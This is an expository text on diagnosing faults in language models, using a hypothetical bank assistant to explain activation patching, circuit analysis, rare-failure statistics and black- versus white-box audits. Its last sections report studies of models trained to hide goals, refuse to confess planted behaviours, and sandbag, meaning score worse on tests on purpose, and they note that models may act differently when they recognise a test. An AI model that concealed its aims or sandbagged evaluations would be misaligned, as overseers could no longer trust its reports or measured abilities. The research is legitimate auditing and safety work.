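M wasn't designed as a set of parts with separate jobs, so she has to decide what counts as a part. The smallest candidate is the neuron, which combines the numbers it receives into one new number, its activation. Neurons form layers, which process the text one after another. She could also examine attention heads, though even Alpaca-7B, a small language model, has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Or she could look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something, such as "this is a student account".

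Her choice of unit affects what she finds. Suppose one layer has 4,096 neurons, and M represents the account type by a fixed pattern of small changes across all of them. If she examines the neurons one at a time, none seems to matter, but if she looks for the pattern, she finds the account type in a single feature. Conversely, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that one neuron can encode several concepts, so a neuron that looks suspicious may also be doing useful work.

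### Scores for individual neurons

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, applied spectrum-based fault localisation to neurons. Unlike the bank's modules, which all run every time, a neuron counts as active only when its output exceeds a threshold, so different neurons are active in different tests. DeepFault counts how often each neuron was active in failed and passed tests, and feeds the counts into Tarantula, Ochiai or a third formula,

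D* = *f*³ / (*p* + *F* − *f*),

where *F* is the number of failed tests, and *f* and *p* are the neuron's counts for failed and passed tests. It then picks the neurons with the highest scores.

Eniser and colleagues tried this on six small image classifiers, three for handwritten digits and three for photographs of things such as dogs and cars. Nobody knew which neurons were faulty, so the test was indirect. They slightly altered the pixels of images that a network had classified correctly, to make the suspicious neurons more active, and then checked how many of the altered images the network still got right. The table shows the results for three of the networks, with ten neurons selected in each.

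| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first network | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| Photographs, first network | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| Photographs, third network | 62% | 88% | 92% | 91% |

Eniser and colleagues conclude that training had not set the suspicious neurons' weights properly. The experiment shows only that these neurons strongly influence the output. A neuron with properly set weights that detects the top stroke of a 7 could also make the network read a 1 as a 7 if its activation increased. The random neurons came from a similar mix of layers, so depth alone does not explain the difference between the two groups. But as with SETA, nobody planted a fault to test whether the method would find it.

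The formulas also identified suspicious neurons in different layers. In the third photograph network, D* placed most of them in the early layers, but Tarantula did not.

### Faults in the data, settings and code

If M's weights are wrong, something in its training made them wrong. Most tools for locating faults in neural networks therefore examine the training program instead of individual neurons. They monitor training for symptoms such as weights that stop changing, or check the program against a list of rules, and then suggest a cause such as a wrong learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights).

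Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, compared four of these tools on 22 faulty programs. A mutation tool had planted the faults in 13 of them. The other nine came from programmers' reports and were the only ones out of 58 that earlier researchers could reliably reproduce. The best tool, DeepFD, found 31% of the known faults on average. It does not identify which layer has the wrong activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output). Without credit for the two answers this affects, its score drops to 21%, about the same as the next two tools. One of those, UMLAUT, advised changing the last layer's activation function to softmax in 20 of the 22 programs, but in 73% of those cases the layer already used softmax.

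Humbatova and colleagues suspected that the scores were low partly because each fault had only one accepted answer. They spent up to 48 hours per program searching for other changes that worked at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. The median for planted faults was 20, and three small digit classifiers account for most of their alternatives. When these alternatives were counted as correct, DeepFD's score rose to 61%.

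The higher figure is generous, because each tool received its best score across all the alternatives. DeepFD often names three or four of the five settings it can report, so it may match one of several dozen fixes by chance. Still, the search shows that there is often no single faulty setting. If a network learns too slowly, for example, a programmer may be able to fix it by raising the learning rate or by training for longer.

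*DeepLocalize* and similar tools mainly examine the network and its training. In *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) argue that this overlooks much of the system. Their tool, FL4Deep, also inspects the data and compares the software installed for training with the software installed where the network runs. They tested it against four earlier tools on 100 faulty programs.

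| Fault | Cases | Best earlier tool | FL4Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, such as missing preprocessing | 19 | 8 | 16 |
| Mismatched software libraries | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Loss function (what training tries to minimise) | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Too little training | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Optimiser (how training adjusts the weights) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Activation function | 26 | 26 | 24 |

The first two rows contain 39 of the 106 faults, but that share doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice, because Morovati and colleagues started with 20 programs that people had posted online and generated the rest by planting faults. FL4Deep has rules written for mismatched libraries, so its perfect score there is unsurprising. In a more useful test, they removed the information that FL4Deep reads from the code, data and environment without running anything. Using only information from the network's training,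 it found 5 of the 19 data faults and none of the mismatches.

The bank cannot repeat M's original training. But if it has fine-tuned M on its own documents, it can check those documents for last year's fee tables before examining the network's internals.

### Copying an activation from a good run

Activation patching tests a part of a finished network without changing its weights. It is like an interface edit, except that the engineer changes a message inside the model. Suppose M correctly writes "1%" when the student row comes first in the fee table and wrongly writes "1.5%" when it comes second. She can proceed as follows.

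1. She runs M on the good version and saves its activations at every layer and every position in the text.
2. She runs M on the bad version and notes the probability it gives to "1%".
3. She runs the bad version again up to one chosen layer, overwrites the activations at one position with those from the good run, and lets M compute the remaining layers as usual.
4. She measures how far the probability of "1%" has moved towards its value in the good run.

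The result is easiest to compare across questions as a share of the gap:

restored share = (*p*(patched) − *p*(bad)) / (*p*(good) − *p*(bad)).

If "1%" has a probability of 0.95 in the good run, 0.05 in the bad run and 0.77 after patching, the copied activations closed 0.72/0.90, or 80%, of the gap. She then repeats the test at other layers and positions. Closing most of the gap at one spot does not prove that the fault is there. If she copies the last layer's entire output just before M writes the rate, she closes the whole gap because she has copied the answer, much as if she had corrected C's final answer. She should look for the earliest point at which the copied activations make a difference.

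In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a version called causal tracing, which creates the bad run by adding random noise to the model's representation of the subject. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to "The Space Needle" reduced that probability to 0.001. They then restored clean activations several layers at a time, usually five, so the method identified a region of the network rather than an exact layer.

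The engineer can also copy in the other direction, from the bad run into the good one, and see what breaks the right answer. The two directions can identify different parts, which is a good reason to try both. Suppose M needs one head to supply the account type and another to supply the row headings. Copying bad activations into either head breaks a good run, so this direction finds both. Copying good activations into only one of them may not rescue a bad run, so that direction can miss both. If instead two heads each supply the account type and either is enough, copying good activations into one rescues a bad run, but copying bad activations into one does no harm to a good run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the same contrast between serial and parallel arrangements.

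Ablation instead removes a part, for example by setting a head's output to zero. It can show that M depends on the head, but not that the head was passing on wrong information. If M stops writing "1.5%" after the engineer removes a head, the head may have been faulty, or M may have lost its ability to read tables. A patched activation is less disruptive because M itself produced it on a similar question. The two methods can still agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in blanks, reports that removing blocks of neurons pointed to much the same layers as causal tracing in both models it tested.

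### Where a fact shows up and where an edit works

An engineer who traces M's mistake to layer 12 would expect to repair it there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had stated correctly. They used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer restored each fact. Then they used ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single layer, to replace the fact with a false one, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They tried this at nine layers.

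Tracing did not predict where the edits would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They interpret this to mean that tracing shows where the model carries the information during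 a run, while an edit made elsewhere can override it.

Later studies qualify this result without overturning it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the usefulness of locating a fact depends on the method. Methods that look for the parts with the most direct effect on the output tend to find those that put an already retrieved fact into words, but edits to the parts that supply the fact were more robust. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts rather than layers, so even the 0.98 correlation does not mean that tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it.

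People also often argue in the other direction, that if an edit at some location fixes a behaviour, the behaviour must be located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this argument on Alpaca-7B, using questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. An earlier method had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness, then pushed their outputs in a fixed direction. This worked much better than pushing 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that truthfulness was located in the heads the probes had picked.

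Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each group of heads. With these stronger edits, random groups often did as well as the selected heads, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They next edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them each matched full fine-tuning, though none of the five had stood out in the probes. If those 24 are typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well.

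An engineer who makes M read the table correctly by retraining one head has therefore found a repair, but she has not shown that the head was faulty. She may also learn more about a repair's effects by trying a small change first than by working out where the model holds the relevant information. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that the effects of a weak intervention predicted those of stronger ones well, including unwanted side effects, and that knowing where the information was located added little to the prediction.

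### Several circuits for one behaviour

The engineer might look for a circuit instead of a single location. A circuit is a small part of the network that still produces the behaviour when the rest is removed. She could then study the circuit to see how M picks a row. Studying it would be most informative if there were only one such circuit.

Méloux and colleagues checked this in networks small enough to test every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In it, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a combination of simple logical steps such as AND and OR. They then started with two ways of computing XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the intermediate steps. Both ways fitted perfectly, in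 a total of 159 places.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. In a somewhat bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so many circuits can get every answer right. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out more candidate circuits. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations did fall as functions were added, up to four. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but say someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

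Work on language models suggests that it does not disappear completely. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples that define a behaviour with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that this can happen because the importance of each connection varies from one input to the next. The search for a circuit averages the importance scores over a limited set of examples and keeps only the connections above a cut-off, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection. The paper does not rule out that a core set of connections stays the same while others change.

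The circuits are not arbitrary, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices a reasonable analyst might make when searching a model with 144 attention heads. The resulting circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. But they showed almost no agreement in how they behaved (a kappa of 0.01, where 0 is chance agreement). If the bank's engineer finds a circuit for reading fee tables, she should repeat the search with other questions and settings, and trust only the parts that recur.

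### Failures that nobody planted

Most of these experiments use facts, logic functions or faults that the researchers chose in advance. Two studies from October 2026 start from mistakes that models made in ordinary tasks. Both use open models, whose weights anyone can download.

*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) gave Gemma 4 models the same mathematics problems with and without details adapted to a local culture. Average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but in 316 of 3,582 pairs the model solved one version and failed the other. The researchers then patched activations between the two runs, in both directions, at the words that differed. These pairs suit patching because each contains a correct and an incorrect run of the same model on nearly the same text. The bank could build similar pairs from its own records by changing one detail of a failed question until M gets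 it right.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used the points at which an overseer stepped in to correct an AI agent to repair the underlying model. The researchers first identified the layers that seemed to cause the mistakes. In each of five model families, they then compared a local repair, which trained only those layers on the corrections, with a full repair, which trained every layer. In the Qwen model, the local repair adjusted 3.3 million parameters and the full repair 15 million. The local repair had to meet criteria that the researchers had set beforehand, including whether the model still handled the cases it had previously got right.

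The results varied between families, and the paper describes localised editing as "neither miracle nor mirage". Training every layer sometimes damaged behaviour that had been fine, and the damage went unnoticed unless someone tested for it. This experiment is more relevant to the bank than one on XOR, but it tests a repair as well as a diagnosis, and Wang and Veitch showed that a repair can succeed in the wrong place.

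Neither study examines a deployed commercial model. Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 accounts do, but they describe faults in the serving system and the product, so they do not test these methods either.

### Whether a fault can have no location

The findings that 200 heads can each correct a model's behaviour and that thousands of circuits can each explain it mainly concern where someone can change or reproduce the behaviour. They don't establish that a learned fault is spread so widely that it has no location, although that may be possible. A plumber can stop a dripping tap by closing the valve under the sink or the one in the street, even though the leak is in the tap.

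Patching allows a more direct test. Suppose M has 1,024 heads and the engineer copies the activations of 16 at a time. If the fault were spread evenly and the heads' effects simply added up, any group of 16 would restore about 1/64 (1.6%) of the gap. If one group restores 80% and random groups restore almost nothing, the fault is concentrated at that level. She should choose the group on some questions and test it on others, since the best of many groups will look good partly by luck. She should also copy activations that M itself produced, because an edit optimised to give the right answer might succeed at almost any group of heads.

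A low score for every group would not prove that the fault is spread out, because two heads may do the same job, or several may have to be right together. She would also need to try larger groups and copy in both directions. A fault spread over every neuron in a layer may still be a single feature, as in the account type example.

The evidence so far does not support the strong form of the claim. Hase and colleagues found that different facts peaked at different layers, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. A model's knowledge as a whole can therefore be widely spread while a single fact is fairly concentrated. M's mistake on the student's question might likewise have a location, but knowing it might be little help to the engineer in finding the source of M's mistakes on card fees. The weaker claim, that there is often no unique location, has much better support, although the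 most complete evidence comes from tiny networks.

The strong claim is most plausible when M fails because it never learned something. Suppose a footnote changes the student rate, and M never learned in training that a footnote can override a table. There may be no head that misreads the footnote and no good run to copy from. The engineer would then have to look for the fault in the training data, which lacks the examples M needed.

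## What inputs and outputs cannot settle

If another company runs M, the bank can only send it text and read its replies. The engineer then cannot answer some questions about a fault, however long she tests, and she could not answer one of them even if she could see everything inside the system.

### Different interiors with the same behaviour

Suppose T charges €10 too much on every transfer abroad. Its program may still contain the rule for the old handling charge, or somebody may have deleted that rule but typed 10 instead of 0 into a table of fixed charges. No outside test can distinguish the two versions because their answers to every question match, but a programmer would have to repair them in different places.

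More often, two interiors would differ on some input that nobody has tried. In 1956, Edward F. Moore proved that no experiment can rule this out for a completely unknown machine. He studied sequential machines, which have a limited number of internal states and move between them by fixed rules. For any such machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, although a different experiment could tell them apart. Fields (2012) quotes the theorem and explains the proof in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*. The rules an engineer infers from a finite experiment may describe the whole machine, or only part of a bigger machine with states the experiment never reached.

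For example, T might return the right fee for the first 1,000 requests each day and then start adding €10. An engineer who sends 1,000 requests in a day sees nothing wrong. If she sends 2,000, she finds this fault but would miss one that starts after 2,000. Her tests can set a lower limit on the number of states T has, but not an upper limit.

Fields stresses that anyone can still assume a simple machine and test that assumption, but the theorem means they can't treat it as proven. The engineer also knows something about M. If its server keeps nothing between requests, M's answer depends only on the request and some random choices, so in principle the engineer could try every request. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token requests.

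This limit applies to any part of the system the engineer sees only from outside. If she has only the customer's question and the final answer, it applies to the whole assistant. A trace that includes each module's inputs and outputs narrows the limit to the inside of each module. Cross-checks between modules do not remove it, because with four modules they are guaranteed to identify only one fault. White-box access removes the limit for T, because a programmer can read T's code. Such access helps less with M, because the same weights may support many different explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found in small networks.

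### Blame depends on what a message means

Suppose a temperature sensor sends its readings to a controller that turns on the heating below 19 °C. The room is at 15 °C, but the sensor sends the reading in Fahrenheit, as 59. The controller treats 59 as Celsius and leaves the heating off. An engineer could make the sensor send 15 or make the controller convert 59 to 15. Either repair would heat the room, so a successful repair doesn't show which module was faulty.

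The general argument needs only a little algebra. Let *f* be a module that turns an input *x* into a message, and let *g* be a module that turns the message into an output. The system as a whole computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). Now take any reversible way of recoding the message, *h*, and define two new modules:

- *f*′(*x*) = *h*(*f*(*x*)), which sends the recoded message
- *g*′(*m*) = *g*(*h*⁻¹(*m*)), which decodes the message before using it

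Then

*g*′(*f*′(*x*)) = *g*(*h*⁻¹(*h*(*f*(*x*)))) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

The new pair gives the same output as the old pair for every input, although the messages between the modules are different. In the heating example, *f* and *g* use Celsius, *f*′ and *g*′ use Fahrenheit, and *h* multiplies the temperature by 1.8 and adds 32. The broken system combines *f*′ with *g*, each of which works correctly in its own pair.

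Suppose a sensor sends a temperature of 59 in Fahrenheit and a controller reads it as Celsius. The sensor is faulty if the specification requires Celsius, and the controller is faulty if it requires Fahrenheit. Without a specification, no level of access can determine which one is at fault. A trace shows the number 59 but not which unit the controller should expect. White-box access shows exactly how each module treats the number, but not which module should change. A swap test can't decide either, because a Celsius sensor and a Fahrenheit controller would each fix the problem. An engineer could also fix it by changing 59 to 15 at the interface, but that assumes the message should be in Celsius.

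The investigator needs information from outside the modules. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this outside-the-box access, which includes documentation, source code, training data and details of how a company developed and deployed a system.

The bank could have the same problem. Suppose M sends T the number 1, meaning 1%, and T treats it as a fraction, so the fee on €2,000 is €2,000. If the bank wrote M's prompt to produce percentages and T's program to expect fractions, both work as designed. The fault is in the interface, and the bank has to choose a convention before anyone can say which side to change. Tursio could attribute its parser's failures to GPT-4.5-preview only because it had already decided what format the model should produce.

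Nobody sets such conventions for the layers inside M. If a programmer doubled every number that one layer sends to the next and halved the weights that the next layer applies to them, M would give the same answers. An unusually large number is therefore not a fault in itself. Activation patching partly avoids this difficulty because it compares two runs of the same network, which encodes information in the same way both times.

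### Faults that need hundreds of thousands of runs

Suppose M takes the rate from the wrong row once in 100,000 runs, independently each time, and the engineer wants a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If *p* is the probability of the mistake in one run, the probability of *n* runs without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She needs this to fall to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

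The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. With *p* = 1/100,000, she needs about 300,000 runs.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. They usually apply it in reverse. After *n* runs without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the bank's assistant passes 1,000 test questions, its failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At 20,000 questions a day, that would mean 60 wrong fees.

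Finding one failure also does not locate the fault. The suspiciousness scores in the earlier bank example used eight failed runs, which would take about 800,000 runs to collect at this rate. After a repair, the engineer would need 300,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100,000.

Someone also has to judge all these answers. If the engineer uses an automatic check that catches 40% of M's mistakes, she needs 750,000 runs instead of 300,000. If a check catches every mistake but also rejects one right answer in 1,000, then 300,000 runs will produce about 300 false alarms and three real failures.

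The formula assumes each run is a fresh sample from the questions customers ask. If M always misreads one unusual kind of account and no other, asking about an ordinary student account 300,000 times will not reveal the fault.

The rule applies at any level of access, but the same fault can appear much more often in a trace than in the final answers. Suppose M uses the wrong row once in 1,000 runs and C corrects 99% of these mistakes. Customers then see one wrong fee in 100,000 runs. An engineer who sees only the final answers needs 300,000 runs, while one who can check M's messages needs about 3,000.

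### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

M can answer correctly even when it had a substantial chance of answering wrongly. For example, it may correctly write "1%" in response to two questions when its chance of writing "1.5%" was 0.001% for one and 10% for the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

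They call the chance that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They first measure this probability, *p*, for each of a few hundred questions and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *S*(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. Finally, they extend the line to questions rarer than any in the sample. To forecast the riskiest of *n* questions, they find the score at which *S*(ψ) is 1/*n* and convert it back to a probability.

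The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Under this assumption, −log *p* for the riskiest question shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

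Suppose the bank's engineer finds that M has a 0.1% chance of using the wrong row on the riskiest question in 100, and a 1% chance on the riskiest in 1,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 3 to 2, or by a third. She can then forecast the next two rows of the table.

| Number of questions | −log₁₀ *p* for the riskiest | Chance of the wrong row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% (measured) |
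| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 12.9% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the share rose to 86%.

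The Gumbel forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the forecasts differed from the true values by less than two percentage points on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

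The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Using multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown, Jones and colleagues varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would make the unwanted choice. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

Most of these tests used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which requires slightly more than black-box access. An engineer who gets only text has to ask each question many times and count the failures. Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually taking 100 answers per question, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. For the bank, taking 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions would require 100,000 runs. The measurements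 would still be rough, since an engineer can't distinguish a 0.1% chance of failure from zero with 100 answers.

The forecasts rest on the assumption that customers will ask many more questions than the engineer, but of the same kinds. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kinds of questions change, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many questions as the sample. The engineer also has to name the behaviour in advance, so she can forecast how often M will use the wrong row, but not how often it will make a mistake she has never thought of. The list of the ten riskiest questions may be more useful for finding faults than the forecast, because it gives her questions on which the mistake is common enough to study with replays and edits.

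### The case for looking inside

Some faults appear only on inputs so unusual that no feasible number of tests is likely to include one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Both limits apply to any engineer who relies on inputs and outputs, even with a trace, and both are reasons to want white-box access.

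In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets auditors see only a system's inputs and outputs, is not enough for outsiders to audit an AI system for risks. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had worked almost entirely with this kind of access, sometimes with a short document about the model.

Their strongest argument, which Moore's theorem supports, is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule out others unless the auditor makes further assumptions. They also point out that the auditor's choice of questions affects the result, and that an auditor with black-box access can't study the parts of a system separately. For example, if a company puts a filter in front of its model, she cannot tell which of the two blocked a request. When she finds a failure, she learns little about how to repair it.

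An auditor with white-box access can use the model's own calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. She can also study its internal activity or train it further to see whether it has hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking that a model does not adapt its answers to the user's political views. With black-box access, she can only collect examples in which it does not. She would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal.

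The engineer could look for the account type inside M in the same way. If no classifier could find it, M would probably not be using it. But a classifier can fail because it is too simple or was trained on too few examples. Casper and colleagues accept that these tools are imperfect and that nobody has yet found a way to analyse a large model thoroughly.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the merits of black-box access and argues that every audit needs at least that much. Auditors can choose new queries, the responses are evidence about the actual system, and the method works regardless of the system's internals. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders more access. The paper says the responses are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the model responds to tests as it does to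 other requests. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs stronger access.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can compare the two kinds of access by training a model to misbehave and asking investigators to find the misbehavior without being told what it is. In an early example from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that rated its answers and to hide this aim. Three of four human teams discovered the aim.

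People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to show one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination, 56 in all.

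The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the investigator could use | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
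| Chat alone | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three special ways of prompting | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6–58.0% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, an automatic auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of five internal tools, on average | White-box | 35–36% |

The three special ways of prompting were choosing the first words of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, and having it continue a text outside the chat format. The internal tools either read the model's activations or changed them. Their average in the last row is calculated from the results Sheshadri and colleagues give for the four equal-sized groups of models.

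That average slightly understates how well most of the internal tools did, because one did much worse than the rest. It was meant to make the model more honest, but it often made the model report faults it did not have. The investigator then pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The other four tools must have averaged about 39%, which is slightly better than chat alone but well below the best black-box tools.

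The results also depended on how the models were trained. The internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 points for models that had learned from conversations. This last group was the hardest, and no tool of either kind beat plain chat there by more than 2.1 points.

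One model was trained to be sceptical of laws that regulate AI. In one version of that model, the investigator found this planted behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with a tool that lists active features, because the features concerned AI regulation and gave the investigator a topic to ask about. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the investigator find this. The investigator then had the model write the user's messages, with a second model supplying varied prompts, and the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

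AuditBench is good evidence that an engineer should try varied prompts before negotiating for access to M's weights, but weaker evidence that white-box access has little value. The three best tools used a second model to write prompts suited to the investigation, and without it they did no better than chat. Three of the internal tools read the model's activity on the same 50 general prompts each time. The benchmark therefore compares finished tools, some of which had more help than others, so it doesn't isolate the value of access.

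The investigator's ability also mattered. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the feature tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the clue. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours planted by brief training may be easier to see inside a network than those that arise by themselves. The internal tools still performed worse, even though this should have favoured them.

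Taylor and colleagues found that looking inside models helped more than studying their inputs and outputs. In their game, one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they scored worse in tests than they could have. A second team had to find out which ones. It spent 160 hours of work reading test answers, trying different prompts and applying probes to the models' activity. It missed one sandbagging model and accused all three that weren't sandbagging, so it classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin for each model.

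The team's main mistake was relying too much on test answers and prompts, where harmless oddities in the honest models looked suspicious. The probes correctly pointed to a sandbagging model, and Taylor and colleagues judged them significantly more effective than the black-box methods. But the probes also raised false alarms, and the team could not tell which probe results to trust. Further training on the test questions restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models, though it sometimes also improved honest models. With five models and one team of investigators, the game is too small to give reliable success rates.

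The results may differ because the tasks differ. A model that flatters people or favours one country shows this in its answers once somebody asks the right question. A model that deliberately does badly can give the same answers as a less able model, so the difference may be visible only inside the model. The same would be true of M if it had read the student rate correctly and then written the standard one.

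The two sides also contradict each other less than it seems. An engineer with white-box access can still use every black-box method, so the extra access can do harm only if it distracts her, as it did AuditBench's investigator. Casper and colleagues also claimed that internal access helps people trace a problem to its source and repair it. Neither game tested this claim, because the investigators had to discover what a model did, not where in its network the behaviour arose.

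If the bank wants to look inside M, it may not need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe two arrangements in which the weights stay with the provider. The engineer could send her tests to the provider's servers, which would run them on M and return only the results, or she could work at the provider's offices under a confidentiality agreement. They note that making the first arrangement flexible and secure enough still needed research.
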